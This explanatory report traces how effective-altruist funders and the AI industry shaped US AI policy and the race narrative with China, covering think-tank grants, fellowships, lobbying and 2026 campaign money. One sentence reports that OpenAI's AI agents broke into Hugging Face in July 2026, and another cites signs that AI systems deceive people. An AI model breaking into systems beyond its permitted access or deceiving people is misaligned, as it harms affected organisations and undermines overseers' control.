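RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks, takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government contracts, so Open Philanthropy's gifts matter much less to RAND as a whole than to its AI work. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for policy training and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, part of which went to a new center for China studies. Four smaller gifts from April 2024 onward added $16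 million, including $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy let Matheny, by then RAND's president, decide how to spend the money. The size of the biosecurity gift is uncertain, since Politico reported $10 million in May 2023 and Open Philanthropy lists $14 million.

Several of the early grants to CNAS, a defense think tank, funded work that opposed racing. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records $400,352 in September 2018 for outreach led by Danzig, who had written the warning against chasing superiority. Open Philanthropy also paid $101,187 for experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe to discuss how to prevent miscalculation over military AI. The large grants came later. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5.1 million over three years from July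 2022, and Good Ventures then gave another $8.3 million. The stated purpose of both grants is only AI policy and governance, so the records don't show how much of the money paid for work on China.

Newer groups were more direct. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, October 2023) described several young Washington institutes, most with links to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on advanced models, and some wanted tighter restrictions on chip exports to China. Rethink Priorities funded one of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and had itself received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Another, Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Matsakis that its co-founder paid for everything himself.

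### From the institutes into office

Matheny's career links more parts of the critics' account than anyone else's. He ran the US intelligence community's research agency before founding CSET. In 2021 and 2022 he worked in the White House as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security and as head of the national security division of its science office. He then became RAND's chief executive. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. It still gave CSET the large grant of August 2021, under his successor Dewey Murdick, and later followed Matheny to RAND with the discretionary gifts.

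Several others made similar moves:

- Saif Khan went from CSET to the National Security Council in April 2021, a month after his Senate testimony, as director for technology and national security.
- Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI in 2023.
- Tarun Chhabra, also a CSET fellow, ran technology policy at the National Security Council from 2021. He later testified to the Senate for Anthropic.
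- Jeff Alstott worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny and then went to RAND.

Kevin Wolf, whom Davis also lists, was the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration from 2010 to 2017, before CSET existed, and became a senior fellow at CSET in February 2022. He publicly praised the controls after they came out, but his time at Commerce isn't evidence that CSET's ideas entered the department. None of the people named here held a Commerce post when the department issued the October 2022 rules, so Triolo's claim about former CSET staff at Commerce still has no named example.

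When CSET announced its enlarged grant in 2021, it pointed out that former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Open Philanthropy had listed preparing people for government as one of its goals when it made the first grant, so the movement of staff was public and intended. Critics infer that these officials brought a belief about the race with them and that the belief decided the policy. The passage of the October 2022 rules that Davis quotes as showing longtermist concerns is about nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, battlefield simulation and surveillance, which any defense official could have given as reasons.

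The record for RAND is stronger in one respect, because the claim of influence comes from the grantee's own chief executive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected the following week. Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND had started six months earlier. Chief executives often tell their staff that the work matters, and analysis can inform a rule without changing its content. Still, this is about the closest the public record comes to linking a grant to a chip rule. The link applies only to the 2023 update of the controls, because the gifts came after the original rules of October 2022.

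### The Horizon fellowships

The fellowship program grew out of CSET too. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran a CSET team studying the AI workforce, kept meeting engineers who wanted to work on policy but had no way to enter the field, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, and in January 2022 it set aside $2,869,940 for a first group of 15 fellows. The program then became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

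Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then look for a host willing to take them. Horizon pays their salaries, usually $105,000 a year, for a year or two. A 1970 law on personnel exchanges allows nonprofits to do this for people working in Congress or federal agencies. Of the first 15 fellows, five went into government: one each to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits. None of the 15 worked at the Commerce Department or the White House, and several worked on biosecurity.

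The program became more influential afterward. By autumn 2023 Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked mostly on biotechnology. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found two fellows who worked directly on chip controls. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill.

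It is less clear whether the program chose people for their beliefs. Horizon says it doesn't screen for views on AI risk. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This suggests that the founders wanted people interested in the subject but didn't require particular opinions, though seeking that interest probably tilted the pool toward effective altruists. A person who knows the fellows told the Examiner that some are skeptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

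Tax records don't show how much of Horizon's funding Open Philanthropy recommended. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of donors' filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, and almost all the rest came from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that pass on a donor's money without naming the donor in the filing. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, such funds are one of the usual channels for the grants it recommends, so Open Philanthropy's share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly everything.

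Ethics specialists objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues their funder has an interest in. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that appeared to be independent.

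### From limiting misuse to limiting China

Triolo's most interesting argument is about how compute governance changed. Training an advanced AI model takes many specialized chips, which only a few companies can make and which governments can count and track, unlike ideas. So researchers who worried about dangerous AI saw chips as a way for governments to gain some control over who built it. Triolo finds early versions of this idea in Bostrom's papers on openness in AI, which he thinks contributed only indirectly, and in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Their concern was misuse by anyone, including terrorists.

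According to Triolo, the concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. China might misuse AI, or it might reach AGI first and use it to gain what he calls "unspecified advantages". The remedy became to help American companies reach AGI and slow Chinese ones down. Sullivan linked advanced computing to national security in a speech in the fall of 2022, and the controls followed that October. Triolo sees the same logic in the Framework for AI Diffusion and in the April 2025 ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

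A rule against misuse by anyone would also apply to American labs, for example by requiring a license to train any model above a certain size. Only a rule aimed at China fits the view that AI is a race, because it restricts buyers by country and leaves American labs free to go as fast as they can.

Triolo is right that the emphasis moved, but the change was less clear-cut than he suggests. CSET was already recommending controls aimed at China in its papers and testimony in 2020, and proposals to restrict everyone continued after the emphasis moved. In April 2023 Alstott, by then at RAND, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan wasn't final. Matheny and Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher whose work Open Philanthropy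 had funded, also supported licensing. People who want to restrict American labs as well as Chinese ones seem to be motivated by worry about dangerous AI in anyone's hands rather than by wanting to win.

Triolo thinks the China policy has been a costly mistake. He puts the cost of the disruption to the chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and he also blames the policy for China's retaliatory limits on rare earths and other minerals. He argues that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China. His most serious fear is that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

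### The stakes in Anthropic

In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, another donor prominent in effective altruism, was also an early backer. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and recommended the RAND gifts, was one of Anthropic's four board members in 2023. That September, Matheny joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose its board, while he was deciding how RAND would spend Open Philanthropy's money.

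Critics think this matters because the same circle was advising the government and had ties to a company that the advice would affect. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few firms able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument could also apply to chip controls, which Anthropic campaigns for, since slowing Chinese labs makes an American lab more valuable. Triolo adds that Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", now strongly favors winning that race.

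Some evidence points the other way. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing in June 2023, tweeting that it "looks like picking winners", although critics thought licensing would benefit the company. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a financially disinterested trustee. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the investment into his philanthropy. That promise removes the motive of personal gain, but if Anthropic prospers, his foundation will have more to spend, including on AI policy.

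### The money still to come

The sums have grown much larger since Davis and Politico were writing. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research center, that more than $200 million of that came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 and had given $7 billion in all.

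Much more money may follow if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that their planned listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Fortune (2026) cited a lower Forbes estimate of about $300 billion over several years. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

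This depends on the listings and on what thousands of employees then do with their shares. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come to his organization. Much of the money may go to causes other than AI policy, since some of the people courting AI company staff are seeking donations for farm animals.

The new money would also make effective altruist funders harder to distinguish from the AI industry, which the critics' account treats as a separate source of influence. Coefficient Giving funds groups that scrutinize AI companies. One of them, Redwood Research, got $36 million, and OpenAI brought it in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if the next wave of donations comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how highly investors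 value those companies. Jacobin, meanwhile, has changed its emphasis. Its August 2026 article *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* blames Silicon Valley for using fear of China to fend off regulation.

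## The case that the technology industry sold the race

"When the Chips are Down", a 2026 preprint by the Cambridge AI risk researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh with Liu, Snell and Hashim, makes the most detailed case against the companies. It traces how technology companies used the story of an AI race with China to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It also describes a role for foundations such as Open Philanthropy, but mainly in the Biden years and as one group among several.

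Liu also wrote the companion article in Transformer, which presents the argument to general readers. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. So two of the four authors work at organizations the foundation funds. The funding doesn't make them wrong, and anyone can check most of their evidence, which consists of testimony, advertisements, contracts and donations. Liu also names the foundation's grants to CSET, RAND and the Horizon fellowships. But the authors had more reason to look closely at companies than at the foundation's grants.

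### A race to AGI, then a race to export

Transformer's account starts with the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. The defense consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. The charge against American companies is that they exaggerated an existing rivalry and used it to get things they wanted for other reasons.

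The first phase came under Biden. Liu describes three ideas that became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would have lasting dominance. These ideas make up most of the winner-take-all view. They implied that the US had to keep China from getting to AGI first, and advanced chips were the easiest thing to withhold. Liu names Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project, CSET and RAND among those who appear to have shaped this thinking, and describes Amodei as a key promoter.

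The dates are a problem for part of this. The first broad chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, so ideas that caught on after it can explain only the later rules. (Schmidt's commission had reported in 2021, and whether it influenced the first rules is a separate question.)

Aschenbrenner, who also appears in the first phase, called in his essay for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Liu puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. It gains if other people act on the essay, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would probably invest the same way.

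The second phase began when Trump returned to office in January 2025. His officials still spoke of a race but redefined winning. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful "distraction" that events had all but disproved. If he was right, there was less reason to deny China chips. The aim became diffusion, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology.

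An article in Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, gives a commercial reason for the turn. In that account, American technology executives had earned about as much as they could under the hardware controls and were looking for sales abroad, and the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The article agrees with Liu about the second phase and does not depend on Liu's sources.

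Transformer points to careers and investments to explain why Trump's officials listened. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, from Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, advised the chief executive of Palantir. Vice President JD Vance had worked at one of the investor Peter Thiel's venture firms, and Thiel put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate race. Trump's inaugural fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI's chief executive, Altman.

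Davis and Triolo use the careers of CSET's former staff as evidence in the same way, but the careers don't show in either case what the government would have done without these people. The case against the industry is stronger in one respect, because several of Trump's officials had business ties to companies that gained from his policy, while CSET sold nothing that the chip rules affected.

Congressional hearings are one place where lawmakers could have picked up the story of a race from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups testimony from the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings by recurring ideas. It finds that industry witnesses connected unfettered AI development with American values and warned against copying China's approach to regulation. Altman made the connection by talking about small businesses, and several senators then made the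 same connection. This is better evidence than a list of quotations because the order in which people spoke is known, but senators who repeated a witness's point may have believed it before the hearing.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and puts more of the responsibility on government. It attributes the narrative largely to officials and policy commentators who came to treat AI as a national security issue. The critics' objections include the commercial interests of technology firms and defense contractors. On that reading, the companies amplified a narrative that people in government were already promoting.

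The preprint also raises concerns about the race narrative's effect in China. Liu reports that the Action Plan came out while Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

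### What the companies asked for

When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, Facebook was in trouble because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square. His Senate argument was the ordinary one that domestic regulation helps foreign competitors, and it didn't involve AGI or a permanent winner.

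Altman reportedly used a more dramatic version even earlier. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is some of the best evidence that the industry sold the race, because the judgment about motive comes from someone who was given the pitch. It also suggests that the pitch didn't persuade that official.

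Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, and Palantir, which sells software to militaries, wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, described the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US, and that the country quickest to build new technology into its war-fighting would win. The Pentagon gave Scale AI a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

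The evidence that this story won the companies their contracts is weaker. Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, after the $249 million deal. The Defense Department was already convinced by then. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, had called on technology companies to work with the military on AI, citing China's ambitions. Wang kept making the argument. The day after Trump's second inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan.

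The companies also cited competition with China as a reason to oppose regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had argued in an essay that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. He used this argument, which is close to the winner-take-all view, to oppose safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

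The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made a similar argument in 2025 against state laws in general. Its chief executive said a "patchwork" of such laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

The fullest example is OpenAI's 2025 response to the White House's request for public comments on the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. It cited beating China as the reason to build data centers faster, expand the government's use of AI, and relax copyright limits on training data. The copyright request has the least to do with national security. Whether authors should be paid when a company trains a model on their books is a question about American law. Competition with China gives OpenAI a reason to want a certain answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is fair.

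*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" alongside similar submissions from its competitors. Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and Anthropic supported the government's effort "as China advances its efforts to build powerful dual-use AI systems".

Few of these requests assume that the winner keeps its advantage forever. A bigger defense budget, lighter regulation and a copyright exception would help a company in any competition with foreign rivals. The lobbying record is therefore much stronger evidence that the industry spread the race narrative than that it spread the winner-take-all view. Anthropic is the main exception, and Altman's "Manhattan Project" and Andreessen's essay are partial ones.

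### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the export controls cover, wants to sell them in China. It has called the controls "misguided" and says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed tighter controls. David Sacks defended the same policy on strategic grounds, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own.

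Anthropic sells access to AI models, refuses to sell it to Chinese-owned companies, and needs many chips itself. Export controls on chips cost it almost nothing in lost sales, slow down competing Chinese labs, and may leave more chips for American buyers. Its campaign for the controls is therefore in its interest, just as Nvidia's campaign against them is in Nvidia's.

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want American leadership, but they mean different things by it. Anthropic means a lead during the few years in which it expects someone to build extremely powerful AI. Nvidia means that customers around the world keep buying American, year after year. Nvidia could hardly accept the winner-take-all view, since it would then be arguing for selling a rival the thing that decides the outcome. One of the industry's most valuable companies therefore has a strong commercial reason to reject that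 view, which is a problem for any account in which "the technology industry" sold it.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by the watchdog group Midas Project, reports that more than 80 influencers on X have likely taken money over more than a year to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". The marketing company Urban Legend appears to have organized the campaigns, and most of the posts weren't labeled as paid. They supported Nvidia's position, but that alone doesn't establish that Nvidia paid for them.

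The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them the patronage of their own government and possibly of others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage arguing that the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the US. If that is right, the story of a race with China lets each company ask Washington for help against a foreign rival while competing mainly with other American companies.

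### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

By the 2026 midterms the companies were spending on elections too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, political nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The total includes Anthropic's contributions, so it covers both sides of the fight over regulation. That is a lot of money for a single issue, but Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million by itself, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit.

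This money came too late to explain the chip controls of 2022 or Trump's change of course in 2025. It is useful mainly as evidence of what the donors wanted next and which messages they expected to work.

| Network | Main known donors | Money raised | Money spent | Federal candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $80.8 million in filings | $37.3 million in filings; at least $54 million by a press count | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |
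| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | $80 million by June 2026, by its own figure | $26.4 million in filings; over $63 million by its own figure | 10 of 17 |
| Meta's four committees | Meta | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | Mostly on state races | Not known |

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, and in the autumn it added a third super PAC to support candidates who favor data centers. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a compilation of election filings, shows that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each and the Brockmans $25 million together, which was more than 90% of what the super PACs raised. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the two investors' total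 political contributions at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly for Republicans.

The filings show less money than the network claimed. It told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that it had raised $125 million in 2025, and later cited $140 million in commitments. Part of the gap may be money that went to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors, and part is money that Brockman promised but didn't give.

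Half of the $37.3 million in the filings supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went to defeating one Democrat, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The network's first two advertisements, in December 2025, show how little the candidates' advertising had to do with AI itself. One praised Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas, for supporting American technology investment "so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. It never mentioned AI. Gober was running to succeed Michael McCaul, who had supported restrictions on AI chip exports to China, so a voter worried about China could reasonably have wanted the opposite of what the donors wanted.

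The second advertisement attacked Bores and falsely said that groups funded by Bankman-Fried were backing him, though his supporters did include people associated with effective altruism. Fortune (2026) reports that by the June primary, super PACs that favor AI safety rules had spent $19 million for him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had supported. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores's allies outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so it is hard to attribute his defeat to the $8 million. The campaign did hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation, and the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give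 again.

The nonprofit Build American AI took the China message to people who weren't following politics. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, describes a campaign in two stages. At first, influencers posted about family routines and personal productivity and mentioned American AI in passing. Some posts were labeled as advertising, but it was not always clear who was paying. Marketing agencies then offered creators thousands of dollars per video to say that China's progress in AI threatened Americans' jobs, data and security. In the suggested scripts, creators talked about this while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because of the focus on China.

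This campaign fits the word "sold" better than anything else in this section. The sponsors wrote the message and paid people to repeat it as if it were their own. But the campaign began years after Washington had taken up the idea of a race, and it was aimed at the public.

Meta was more interested in state governments, which were passing AI laws while Congress was not. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee, according to filings obtained by Politico and reported in Freeman's *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (2026). Two more committees, one for each party, then backed candidates in Texas and Illinois. The strategist who ran the American Technology Excellence Project said in Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025) that state legislators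 should "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". State legislators have no say over chip exports or military AI, so the mention of adversaries served as an argument against state regulation.

Meta reduced its funding of the committees, which returned $25 million to it in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments". The California committee did spend about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

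Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit parent of the Public First network, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Most news outlets assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign advertisements, but Anthropic later told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that gets $20 million for public education can save other donors' money for elections.

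Anthropic's share of the total is also smaller than some reports suggest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from the company. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) shows that the group had announced that total by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Its share was therefore a quarter at the time and perhaps two-fifths after its second gift. Most of the nonprofit's other large donors are secret, as are most of Build American AI's.

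Anthropic's employees gave directly to the super PACs, which must by law name their donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists about $3.2 million from them, including $1 million from Amodei, out of the $4.9 million that the main Public First super PAC had raised by the end of September. The network's Democratic super PAC spent $18.5 million, $15 million of it for Bores, and its Republican one spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer, including its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Transformer shares these donors' concern about AI risk, but its numbers come from federal filings. The network's own figure of $63 million is much higher, and the super PACs' filings don't explain the difference.

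Public First also talked about China. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that one of the group's first advertising campaigns praised Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting export controls that keep AI chips from China. Anthropic announced its first gift with a call for policy that would "keep America ahead in the AI race". So voters heard about the race from both networks, with one using it to argue against regulation and the other to argue for regulation at home and export controls on chips.

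The win rates in the table are weak evidence of which network was more effective. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, most of whom would have won anyway, and some had hardly any record on AI. Both networks spent mainly on primaries, where small sums have more effect. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's calculation that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In the largest exception, Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost.

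Public First could point to the House victories of Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written major state AI laws. Wiener wrote SB 1047. Public opinion probably helped them as much as money did, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

Leading the Future can't be sure that the candidates it helped will support its positions. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

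## The funders' and safety researchers' own account

Open Philanthropy has explained its AI grants in public posts since 2015. It says it funds work that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and it counts competition between AI developers among the causes of the danger. The reasons it gives have little to do with beating China. Effective altruism has no spokesperson who could answer critics for the whole movement, according to Khaleej Times, and its members disagree about China. Their reply is spread across the foundation's posts, the writings of Muehlhauser, who handled its AI policy grants, and the work of researchers in the same circle.

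### What the foundation says it pays for

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote shortly before Biden took office, opens with a story about nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on what might happen to its arsenal. Ash Carter, one of the task force's experts, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Carter then helped draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

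Muehlhauser added that he wasn't comparing AI to loose warheads or calling for urgent arms control. He wanted an example of how much good can come from governing a technology. The story also shows that the foundation openly hoped to change policy. Funding a report that becomes law is roughly what the critics describe, so the dispute is mostly about which ideas the money supported.

Muehlhauser was unsure which policies to want. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make one more likely by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of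 harm, its average value falls to 20.

Open Philanthropy preferred to pay for research, for training people, and for advice to governments on subjects such as "great power technology competition", the heading under which Muehlhauser mentioned CSET. In a footnote, he said the foundation had no concrete list of policy goals because its expectations were still changing. CSET was almost two years old by then, and the foundation still had no such list, so it is unlikely to have created CSET to get chip controls. This doesn't show what CSET's researchers would do with their freedom.

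The foundation has kept to this position. When it collected its staff's main writings on AI in October 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. Berger wrote in March 2026 that it still had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was funding a range of approaches. Its fastest-growing grants were for technical safety research, which had little to do with geopolitics. They rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

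Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) gives three reasons for concentrating on the worst outcomes. Companies can't earn much by preventing disasters that would fall on everyone, so the market neglects the work. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. And governments have been slow to react. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, which leaves a lot for philanthropy to do. Coefficient Giving's appeal to other donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), opens with AI systems that beat human experts at virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens, and with signs that AI systems deceive people.

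The update also says that some people had mistakenly taken the foundation to oppose AI development or technology in general. Partly to correct them, the foundation changed its AI program's name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen likewise respond to people who think safety gets in the way of progress, calling safety a precondition for continued innovation. By 2025 the foundation evidently felt more threatened by people who thought it wanted to stop AI than by people who thought it wanted to win a race.

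### Why chips

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published six months after the first broad chip controls, Muehlhauser (2023) listed policies he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. He said the opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, and that any of the policies might do more harm than good.

Most of the twelve proposals would regulate American companies. The government would track advanced chips and require a license to assemble large clusters of them. Developers of the most capable models would also need a license and would have to meet rules on security, testing and incident reporting. Very large data centers would have a switch to cut their power in an emergency, which as far as he knew most lacked.

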